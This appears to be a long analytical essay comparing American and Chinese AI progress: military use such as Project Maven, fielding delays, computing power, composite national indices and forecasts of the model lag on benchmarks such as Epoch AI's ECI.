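Maven fits this pattern. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites, an American intelligence official said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but in it the larger gain came from computer vision, the older and narrower technology. Large models probably matter more at headquarters, where staff have good network connections and must read thousands of reports.

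However, combat experience is hard to assign to one country. American forces used Maven to give Ukraine target coordinates in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, so some of Ukraine's early experience was with an American system. NATO has since bought its own version of Maven.

### Who thinks which country is ahead

Few analysts rank the American and Chinese forces outright. The case for the United States rests on systems in service. CSIS describes Maven as enabling a revolution in military intelligence and targeting, and RUSI considers the American and Israeli operations in Iran new in scale and pace. Neither tries to measure what China has in service, so they show that American use of AI is extensive but not that it exceeds China's.

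The case for China is mostly about speed. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China is quickly trying out many modest uses of AI, while American defence procurement has long "moved at a glacial pace", as Hvylya reports. China also subsidises companies that adapt civilian products for military use. The Decoder reports that the military parade in Beijing in September 2025 prominently featured drones and autonomous combat aircraft. The parade showed that the vehicles exist, but not that they can operate without a human controller.

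Slow procurement is a weakness for the United States. CSET calls the process for approving new software on government networks a major barrier to getting it to troops. But the argument that this puts China ahead compares how fast China requests systems with how fast the United States puts them into service. The PLA has obstacles too, including a requirement in many tenders that bidders have operated for at least three years, which excludes younger companies. And Maven's user base grew fivefold in 16 months despite slow American procurement.

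The public evidence therefore suggests that the United States is ahead in using AI in real operations. The evidence on whether China is catching up is much weaker. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it may have AI systems that it has had no opportunity to use in one.

### Can the military gap be measured in months?

American experts often say that China is about six months behind the United States in AI. In *U.S. military wants AI dominance*, this estimate refers to the most advanced models, and it is close to the lags on general benchmarks. It would apply to the armed forces only if both countries took equally long to put a new model into service.

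Anyone who tries to calculate a military lag from public events can get almost any answer.

| American event | Chinese event | Apparent Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon starts Project Maven, 2017 | Requests for decision software appear in CSET's data, from 2023 | about 6 years |
| Palantir announces Claude for classified networks, November 2024 | A PLA unit asks for a cyber training system that works with DeepSeek, March 2025 | 4 months |
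| The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil, December 2025 | The same request, March 2025 | 9 months ahead |

Each row compares different stages or different kinds of system. The six years in the first row are especially misleading because CSET's data begin in January 2023 and can't include earlier requests. In the last row, one unit's request counts the same as a service open to three million people.

A well-supported estimate of China's lag would need dated figures on the same measure for both countries. The American system Maven had 20,000 users in May 2025 and 100,000 in September 2026. If that number grew at a constant percentage rate, it passed 50,000 in late February 2026. If China had announced on 5 December 2026 that 50,000 of its troops used a comparable system, its lag in users would be a little over nine months. China has published no such number, and no estimate of its military lag in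 months has better support than the rows above.

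## Why do the rankings differ, and can they be combined into one?

The rankings differ mainly because some countries take longer than others to start using new models. A country whose organisations install new models much sooner than another's can have better AI in daily use, even if its own developers are behind. The order can also depend on what share of organisations use AI, whose models they run, and how many chips they have.

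### From completed models to models in use

The fielding delay is the time between a model's completion and its routine use by an organisation. Suppose that each country uses only its own models, that country A's models lead country B's by L months, and that the fielding delay is dA months in A and dB months in B.

On date t, organisations in A use models that A's developers completed on date t − dA. Organisations in B use models that B's developers completed on date t − dB, and A's developers had equally good ones L months before that. A's lead in use is the difference:

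A's lead in use = (t − dA) − (t − dB − L) = L − (dA − dB)

Suppose A's developers are seven months ahead of B's, and organisations use new models after a delay of 14 months in A and five months in B. On 5 December 2026, organisations in A would be using models from early October 2025. Those in B would be using models from early July 2026, which are as good as the ones A's developers had in early December 2025. A's lead in use is therefore 7 − (14 − 5) = −2 months, which puts B two months ahead. The order reverses whenever A's extra delay is longer than its lead in models.

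An analyst must measure the lead and the delays from the same event, so if the lead is based on release dates, the delays should also start at release.

Nobody publishes fielding delays by country, and the delays in this example are invented. Real delays probably vary more within a country than between countries. The Pentagon says it integrated one version of Gemini within four days of the model's commercial release, but replacing Claude in its classified systems was expected to take months.

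The formula also assumes that organisations replace their models continuously. If they upgrade every R months instead, the model in use is between d and d + R months old, or d + R/2 months on average. Suppose organisations in A need six months to field a model and upgrade every three months, while those in B need five months and upgrade once a year. The average model in use is then 7.5 months old in A and 11 months old in B. Although B fields models faster, A's lead in use is 10.5 months, which is 3.5 months longer than its lead in building models.

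### When B runs A's models

If organisations in B can buy A's models on the day they come out, how far B's developers are behind (L) drops out of the formula, and only the difference between the delays remains.

| Models that organisations in B use | A's lead in use (dA = 14, dB = 5) |
|---|---|
| B's own, seven months behind | −2 months |
| A's, which reach B three months late | −6 months |
| A's, which reach B on the release date | −9 months |

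This is how the UAE and Singapore can lead the world in AI use without building the best models. China is closer to the first row because the leading American developers don't officially sell there.

B's position in the last row depends on A's permission. If A cuts off access, as the US government briefly did with Claude Fable 5, organisations in B have to deploy a replacement, which takes another five months in this example. A country with no strong developer of its own would probably choose an open-weight model, and the best of those have recently been four to six months behind the frontier.

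### The share of organisations that use AI

The formula compares the models that users have and ignores how many users there are. Suppose A and B have the same number of organisations, and 25% of those in A use AI but only 10% of those in B do. B's users still have models two months newer, which is worth 2.3 points on the ECI at the frontier's usual rate of progress.

B would gain more from AI in total only if each of its users gained more than 2.5 times as much as a user in A. Two months of progress will rarely make that much difference to someone who drafts letters, but it could when a task requires a minimum level of ability. If B's newer model is the first that can reliably run a warehouse robot, A's warehouses can't use the older model for that job, however many users it has.

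### Computing power limits how many copies run

Every running copy of a model takes up chips and memory. The number of copies in use is therefore the number people want to run or the number the available chips can run, whichever is smaller. A country that is short of chips can't raise its use of AI by approving models faster.

Chips are much scarcer in China than in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Analysts convert other chips into H100s by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which makes Colossus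 2 equivalent to nearly 1.2 million H100s.

If one copy of a large model needs eight H100s and can answer 100 people at once, Horinger could serve about one million people at once and Colossus 2 about 14 million.

The backward lag can also be measured for data centres. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre was equivalent to 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and the record reached 100,000 on 2 September. Horinger's present size is therefore 26 months behind the record, more than three times China's lag in models. China may have a somewhat larger site, and a company can spread its work over several sites. But Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

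Electricity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, about 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in September. They have 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so Huawei's chips do about 40% as much calculation per watt. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that China's data centres account for about 0.72% of the country's generating capacity, a smaller share than in the United States, and that China's grid has room for more.

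National totals are less certain than figures for single sites. Measured by electricity, China has about 59% as much data-centre capacity as the United States. If all Chinese data centres did 40% as much calculation per watt as American ones, China would have slightly less than a quarter of the American computing power. This estimate is rough, because much of the electricity runs ordinary websites and China also has many Nvidia chips, but it agrees fairly well with a direct count of known AI supercomputers. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their computing power and China about 15%, or a fifth of the American total.

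China will find it hard to catch up using chips it makes itself. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and holds the model while it runs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplied together, these figures mean that Nvidia's lead in total computing power falls from about 200 times to about 100. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly finds that even if Huawei's production grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's.

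Nvidia sells to customers all over the world, so these multiples compare two companies and overstate the gap between the two countries. Imports can also narrow that gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

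Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for several years. Switching to Chinese chips is easier for running finished models. SemiAnalysis once reported that DeepSeek processed most of its tokens on Western hardware, but in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash.

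A country can get more use out of its chips if its models need less computing power. The institute behind the index that 刘 describes says that leading Chinese models are 30.4% more efficient than American ones. But it measures efficiency by dividing each model's test score by the computing power used to train it, which favors smaller models. A model that scores 50 after 100 units of training gets a ratio of 0.5, while one that scores 45 after 50 units gets 0.9, even if the first developer could also have built the second model with 50 units. The ratio also counts only the computing power used in training, so it doesn't show how many copies of a model a given number of chips can run.

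### The case for diffusion

People have long disagreed about whether models or use should count for more in judging how powerful a country is. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for use in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

Ding thinks general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, matter more to a country's rise than dominance of the newest industries, which is a common explanation. These technologies can raise productivity in almost every industry, but they take decades to do so. The country that spreads them most widely gains the most, whoever invented them. Spreading them takes large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

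Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific industry of its time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, which American colleges supported by training many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because computers spread faster through the rest of the American economy.

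On this theory, a lead of seven months in models matters very little, because adoption can take decades, as it did with electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David found that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened. Their share took another two decades to reach half. Factories gained little at first because they put electric motors into buildings designed for steam. The large gains came after they rearranged their machines and rebuilt their floors.

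Unlike many people who use the theory, Ding doesn't conclude that China will win because it concentrates on applying AI. In earlier work, Ding argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that observers overrate China when they look mainly at its inventions.

One objection is that three historical cases can't establish a general law. The United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant resources before 1914, and Japan had a banking crisis in the 1990s, so the spread of technology may have been one of several causes.

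AI may also spread much faster than electricity did. Even by Microsoft's low estimate, about a third of working-age Americans use it four years after ChatGPT's launch. If the whole process takes five years instead of 40, a seven-month lead is a much larger part of it. Defenders of Ding's theory can answer that opening a chatbot is like buying an electric lamp, and that reorganising a business around AI will still take years. Nine in ten executives surveyed reported no effect on productivity or employment so far, which fits that answer, but we would see the same result if AI were less useful than electricity.

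### The case for the frontier

The opposing argument is that AI, unlike electricity, can help to improve itself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American developer that uses its newest models for its own research before releasing them. By early 2026 in the scenario, this speeds up its algorithmic progress by 50%. The better algorithms produce better models, which speed up the research again. A lead of a few months could then become a decisive advantage in cyber operations or weapons before most firms have changed how they work.

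The fielding delay helps explain why this is plausible. A bank may need a year to put a model into service, but Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review. The delay in AI research is close to zero, so slow adoption elsewhere in the country can't erase the lead. The frontier-first argument is therefore also about diffusion, but into one small industry that uses AI to build better AI.

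Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson state in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that progress can keep accelerating only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research with a fixed number of chips. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, each round of improvement comes sooner than the last, but if it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows.

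Even if progress accelerates, the lag in months need not grow. If both countries go through the same acceleration seven months apart, the gap in points widens but the follower is still seven months behind. The lag grows only if something slows the follower down. China could realistically be slowed by having too few chips to run many automated researchers, or by the leader keeping its best models secret so that nobody can copy them.

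So far, the gap in scores has widened, but the time by which China lags has not clearly grown and is still close to its average since 2023. The frontier has risen faster since late 2024, but that acceleration began with reasoning models, which Chinese developers soon built too. The acceleration therefore isn't good evidence that AI-assisted research is speeding up progress.

Supporters of the frontier-first view can fairly reply that a recent acceleration at the frontier can't affect the backward lag yet. Three years of fairly steady lags are evidence against the lead having compounded over that period, but they can't rule out that it has just started to compound.

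Computing power may also limit the effect. Automated researchers can propose thousands of experiments in a day, but each experiment needs chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, generating ideas faster will speed up research only a little, and the advantage will go to the country with the most computing power. The United States also leads in computing power, so this limit weakens the case for runaway progress more than the case for an American lead.

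Ding's theory has much better historical support than the frontier-first argument, which relies on a process with no close precedent. Both can also be right over different periods. For example, a lead of a few months at the frontier could matter a great deal in a cyber conflict in 2027 but hardly affect living standards in 2050.

### What composite indices measure

A composite index weights several indicators and adds them into a single score. Whoever chooses the weights has to take a position in this dispute, because the weights determine how much models and use count.

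Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* is among the best-documented combined rankings (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). It compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars. On each indicator, the best country gets 100, the worst gets 0, and the others are scored in proportion between them. A weighted average of the indicators gives a score for each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars gives the total. Four senior members of the team each chose weights between 0 and 10, and the tool uses the median of their choices.

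An indicator's share of the total score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight.

| Indicator | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the country's supercomputers | 4.6% |
| Whether the country has a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Number of AI laws passed | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Number of notable AI models | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6% |
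| Balance of men and women among AI workers | 2.9% |
| Share of people or firms that use AI | 0% |

In the index, a country gains 4.4 points if its government publishes an AI strategy, which is more than the country that builds the most notable models gains for building them. Those 4.4 points were also more than the gap between the UAE in fifth place and Japan in ninth. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the share of businesses using AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries, so the ranking relies on almost no direct evidence of use.

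Missing data are another problem. When a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool uses the median of all the countries. About 10% of the total score comes from LinkedIn data, which are a poor guide to the workforce in countries where few people use LinkedIn, such as China.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. The United States then scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. China had scored 40.17 in the previous edition, but the drop doesn't show that China got worse at AI, because the indicators changed and each country's score depends on how well the others did.

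The Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media created and The Observer now publishes, is broader. Its latest edition compares 93 countries on 108 indicators, according to Taiwan News. The indicators cover talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, commercial ecosystem and government strategy. The index combines totals with figures relative to a country's population and economy, according to SecurityInformed's report on the 2024 edition. This helps small countries and hurts India, which is third on Stanford's index but 17th on this one.

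Some indices hardly measure AI. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, lists fixed telephone lines, tariffs and the reliability of the postal service among the components of the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. These may well help a country adopt AI, but they don't measure whether it has. Such indices may explain why the Federal Reserve found China well below most advanced economies on some rankings.

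An index that emphasises deployment can reverse the usual order at the top. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) argues that intelligence in a data centre has little economic value until it is put to work in factories, ports, power systems and hospitals. It ranks China first, with 96.0 points, and the United States outside the top eight.

| | Stanford, data for 2024 | Global AI Index, latest edition | FNTV index, 2026 |
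|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 1st | below 8th |
| China | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| India | 3rd | 17th | below 8th |
| South Korea | 4th | 5th | 2nd |
| United Kingdom | 5th | 4th | below 8th |
| Singapore | below 5th | 3rd | 4th |

The FNTV index is an opinion piece, and only 5.2 points separate China in first place from Finland in fifth, so small changes could reorder the countries. The index is better evidence that the choice of indicators can change the winner than that China is ahead in deployment. South Korea does well on all three indices, which suggests that its high position depends less on the choice of method.

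Indices that rank countries in the same order can still show different gaps between them. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, working with Peking University, also ranks the United States first and China second. 刘 reports scores of 78.44 and 60.49, so China has 77% of the American score, compared with 47% on Stanford's index. The United States scores almost the same on both indices, but they use different indicators, so the percentages don't measure the same gap. On the Chinese index, the gap shrank from 22.02 points in 2023 to 17.95 in 2025.

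A publisher can also change countries' ranks by redefining a single indicator. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) assigns international patents by the origin of the inventor, while earlier editions used the origin of the first-named applicant. If an engineer in India invents something for an American company, the credit moves from the United States to India. Deciding whether to credit Google DeepMind's models to London or California involves a similar choice.

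### How weights change the winner

Suppose that country A scores 1.0 on models and 0.4 on use, while country B scores 0.8 and 0.7. If models have weight w and use has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

A = 1.0w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.6w

B = 0.8w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 + 0.1w

A's total is higher when w is more than 0.6, which means models count more than 1.5 times as much as use. The 1.5 is B's advantage in use (0.3) divided by A's advantage in models (0.2).

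| Weight of models | Weight of use | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | tie |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.77 | A |

Reasonable people could choose any of these weights, so the index doesn't determine which country leads. Publishers could show this by reporting who leads across a range of weights. If experts think models should get between 30% and 80% of the weight, A leads over 40% of that range and B over the other 60%.

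The ranking depends on the scale as well as the weights. Suppose the publisher sets the highest use in the world to 1.0, then adds a country with twice that level of use. This halves every other country's use score, to 0.2 for A and 0.35 for B. At equal weights, A now scores 0.60 and B 0.575, so A has overtaken B even though neither country has changed.

Adding the scores also lets excellent models make up for a lack of use. Multiplying them is closer to how the two combine in practice, because a model that nobody uses produces nothing. If the publisher multiplies the scores at equal weights and takes the square root, A gets 0.63 and B gets 0.75. A then leads only if models count more than about 2.5 times as much as use, compared with 1.5 times when the scores are added.

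A country leads its rival under every weighting only if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. If A's score for use were 0.7 instead of 0.4, A would lead B with any positive weight on models, and analysts would not need to agree on the weights.

The United States comes close to this position over China on some sets of measures. The Chinese institute puts China second on each of its five dimensions. If the United States is first on all five, changing the dimensions' weights cannot put China ahead. Changing the weights of the indicators within a dimension still could, because China leads on some of them. In Stanford's 2023 data, for example, China had nearly three times as many new AI patents as the United States. If the list of measures also includes the number of AI users or factory robots, no country leads under every weighting.

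Dividing by population can change which country comes first, even if the weights stay the same. In Stanford's ranking for 2023, the United States led China by 70.06 to 40.17 in total. Per person, Luxembourg came first with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Totals are better for judging how much a country can do in the world, and figures per person for judging how far AI has reached its people.

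Stanford HAI lets users change the weights, and its research director, Vanessa Parli, acknowledges in its announcement that people differ on what defines a country's standing. Users still need a reason to choose one set of weights over another, and the best reason is that it suits a decision they are using the ranking to make.

An official who controls chip exports should give most weight to models and computing power, because those are what the controls can affect. A company that wants to sell an AI tutor needs to know how many people already use AI and can pay for it, but not who built the best model. A general needs to know how many units have a working system and how old its model is. A hospital worried about criminals using Chinese open-weight models should look only at how well the best of those models can attack a network.

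## Can a measured lag be used to forecast?

People often forecast when a Chinese model will match an American model's ability by adding the usual lag to the date the American model first showed it. JPMorganChase, for example, predicts that China will develop technology comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Adding Epoch AI's seven-month average to that model's release on 7 April 2026 gives early November.

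A measured lag can be used to forecast only if the lag is stable, Chinese developers keep their access to chips and to American models' outputs, and both countries go on improving their models in the same way.

### How well the usual lag has predicted

Epoch AI's September 2026 scores can be used to test whether the lag has been stable. American developers set 13 records on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026. Chinese models had matched 10 of them by the time Kimi K3 came out.

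| American record | Released | First Chinese model with at least the same score | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 7.2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 3.8 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 months |
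| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 months |

The average lag is 6.5 months for both the first five records and the last five. A forecast of 6.5 months would have been off by less than three months every time. That is accurate enough to plan a year ahead, but not to predict the month a Chinese model will arrive.

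The average is probably a little low because it leaves out the three records that Chinese models had not yet matched. If K3 is still China's best model, GPT-5.4 Pro has gone unmatched for nine months, close to the longest wait in the table. The rule would also have failed badly for GPT-4, which Chinese models took more than a year to match.

These are lags in general capability. The worry about Mythos Preview is mostly about its hacking skills, for which the lag may be different.

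### The same lag can hide a growing gap

The same lag in months means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year on the ECI, a seven-month lag was a gap of 3.5 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. At 14 points a year, it is a gap of 8.2 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

A bank worried about criminals using Chinese open-weight models therefore has as much time to prepare as before, but has to prepare for a bigger jump in capability.

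Estimates of how much the frontier sped up vary. In an earlier analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, while growth in the length of tasks that models can complete became only 40% faster, in October 2024. The increase from 6 to 14 points in the later analysis is larger, about 130%, partly because that analysis compares reasoning models with other models instead of looking for a break in a single line.

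The frontier may have sped up again in 2026. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a record of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range and 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5, which came out five months earlier. At that rate, the record would rise 16 points in seven months. One model is weak evidence of a new trend, and a point or two of the rise may come from Epoch AI re-estimating its scale.

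### Will China overtake the United States?

In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trend lines to the best models on two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, the lines project that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027, and that Moonshot will pass Anthropic as early as February 2027. On the ECI, they project that Chinese models will never catch up.

It is too early to judge either forecast, but K3 had fallen from third to ninth place on Artificial Analysis's index by mid-September, which is early evidence against the first.

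These forecasts also depend heavily on which models the trend lines include. Between 1 December 2025 and 16 July 2026, the best Chinese score on the ECI rose by 10.9 points and the best American score by 9.4. If both countries had kept up those rates, China would have overtaken the United States on the ECI too, in late 2028. scaling01's trend lines also include older models, and on those lines China isn't catching up. Fable 5.2 has since made an early crossing look much less likely.

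Percentage gaps give even worse forecasts. 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap comes from LiveBench, a benchmark on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The gap had been about 9% in May. A straight line through the 9% and 3% gaps reaches zero in mid-December 2026, although V4.1 Flash ranked only sixth on LiveBench in September.

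scaling01's forecast that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027, 11 months after its release, is more useful because it has a target and a date. The target is an ECI score of 161, which scaling01 estimated because Anthropic never published one. The 90% band around the line runs from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, or from 8.7 to 14.4 months after release.

The real uncertainty is wider than the band, because the band covers only errors in the position of the line, and individual models score above or below the line. The band is also calculated for a target of exactly 161, while scaling01's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 158 to 166. If the true score is 166 and Chinese models gain 14 points a year, they need about four months longer to reach it.

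scaling01 also fitted lines to individual developers, and these give earlier dates: 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai. A country's best model can't arrive later than its fastest developer's, so the March date and the December dates can't all be right. The lines for single developers rest on fewer models, which makes them less reliable.

No Chinese model in Epoch AI's September data had reached 161. K3's score had risen from scaling01's preliminary figure of 155.5 to 157.3, but Fable 5's had also risen, from 160 to 162.5. Mythos Preview's score would probably have risen by a similar amount, leaving K3 no closer to it.

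Those data leave out several later Chinese models, the newest of which is Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion, so even by Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.4 seems closer in performance to K3 than to Mythos Preview.

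By 5 December, almost eight months had passed since Mythos Preview's release, so the simple seven-month forecast has probably failed, though only by a month so far. The range from scaling01 has not yet begun.

### Where "nine months behind" comes from

On 27 November 2026, Ahmed reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The headline attributes this to export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and software, and the American crackdown on distillation.

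The figure almost certainly comes from DeepSeek. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) traces it to an article in The Information about internal discussions at DeepSeek in October. DeepSeek's researchers estimated the gap at about three to six months and thought it could widen to nine if American companies blocked distillation completely.

The headline leaves out that condition. It also lists export controls as a cause, but the estimate can't include the effect of the latest US restrictions, because the researchers made it before the government announced them on 16 November.

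A lag of nine months on the researchers' measure may not correspond to nine months on the ECI. The researchers started from a lag of three to six months, while the best estimate on the ECI is already seven or eight. If losing distillation adds three to six months on any measure, the lag on the ECI would grow to between 10 and 14 months.

American companies have restricted distillation but haven't stopped it. They began policing it much more aggressively in September, and Parekh reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. But *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says that Moonshot has switched to distilling models from those two companies. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) says that distillation can also weaken chip controls, because Chinese developers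 can build on abilities that American companies paid to develop.

The November restrictions may matter more. Since 19 November, data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil have needed an American licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced chips. Existing sites have 90 days to get one. Most of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were in data centres outside China, and Moonshot used them to train K3.

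The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Suppose every new Moonshot model came out 4.4 months behind the American frontier, as K3 did, and no other Chinese developer set a record. With a new model every six months, the lag would grow from 4.4 months at each release to 10.4 just before the next, and average 7.4. With one a year, it would reach 16.4 months and average 10.4. Other Chinese developers would probably fill part of the gap, but Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late too, and the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

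If Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, slips to mid-2027, it will arrive around or after the end of scaling01's range for matching Mythos Preview. A trend line fitted in July could not reflect a rule announced in November.

A change in research direction could also make the old lag a poor guide. Chinese developers copied reasoning models quickly because the idea took little extra computing power to try. scaling01 thinks American developers are now moving to models with about ten trillion parameters, more than three times as many as K3 has. If most of the next gains come from size, knowing what to build will help developers much less if they don't have enough chips.

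American policy could change the lag in the other direction. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen if American companies slowed down to gain time for safety work. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, such as through distillation and smuggled chips.

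Suppose China is eight months behind, both countries gain 14 points a year, and the United States stops improving. China catches up in eight months if it keeps improving at the same rate. If half of that rate depends on American models and chips, and the United States cuts off both, China needs 16 months.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) saw only a slim chance of catching up with the US, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said the truth may be that "the gap is actually widening", GovConWire reported. One analyst told Semafor that the officials might be lobbying the Chinese government to let their companies buy Nvidia chips.

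The slim chance has no deadline, so nobody can score it yet. Tang's remark can be compared with the ECI.

| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2026 | 155.1 | 146.5 | 8.6 points | 8.9 months |
| 16 July 2026 | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5.2 points | 4.4 months |
| 5 December 2026 | 174 | 157.3, if K3 is still the best | 16.7 points | 9.0 months |

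The gap narrowed over the next six months, so Tang was wrong at first. By December it was probably much wider in points than in January, but about the same in months. The middle row also makes China look better because it uses the day of K3's release.

A forecast by the security company Recorded Future (2025) was more accurate. In May 2025, it judged that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States on its desired timeline, but that Chinese models might outperform American ones at times or in some areas. No Chinese model in Epoch AI's September 2026 data had led the ECI, but K3 beat every American model on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for designing web pages. Recorded Future also estimated a lag of three to six months, based on ratings like Arena's. On the ECI, the lag in early May 2025 was 4.7 months.

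State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* more boldly predicted that a Chinese developer would reach first place on a major leaderboard, such as Arena's overall ranking or Artificial Analysis's index, by October 2026. That prediction very probably failed. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese models on Arena had reached the top five but not first place when State of AI last updated its page. K3 did win on WebDev Arena, but that doesn't count because State of AI excludes victories on narrow tasks.

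Two of these predictions were about who would be first, which is easier to score than a lag. However, this kind of prediction is scored as right or wrong, regardless of how close it came. State of AI was right that Chinese models would get much closer to the top, but its prediction about first place still counts as wrong.

### What a testable claim must state

Most public claims about the lag are too vague to score. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that China's lag has shrunk from up to five years to just a few months. The White House adviser David Sacks put the lag at three to six months, according to Wccftech. Recorded Future and DeepSeek's researchers gave the same range in statements made 17 months apart. These matching estimates suggest a stable lag only if all three sources were measuring the same thing.

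A testable claim about a lag has to name the measure and the date of the data, because Epoch AI revises old scores. It also has to name the models, so that readers can check whether a newer or better one is missing. It needs a rule for when the lag starts and whether a model counts from its release or its first internal use. It must also give an interval and say whether the lag is backward or forward. A forecast needs a deadline too.

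Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's top models lagged "by several months or more". In testable form, the claim could read:

On 16 April 2026, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which scored 150.9 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The first American model with a higher score, Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), was publicly released on 18 November 2025, so GLM-5.1's backward lag was 4.9 months, with a range of 4.9 to 8.3 months.

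The range comes from repeating the calculation with each end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for GLM-5.1, 149.3 and 152.0, while leaving the American scores unchanged. At the lower end, GPT-5 becomes the first American model with a higher score, which moves the starting date back to August 2025. At the upper end, the first is still Gemini 3 Pro. Resampling both countries' scores together would give a better interval.

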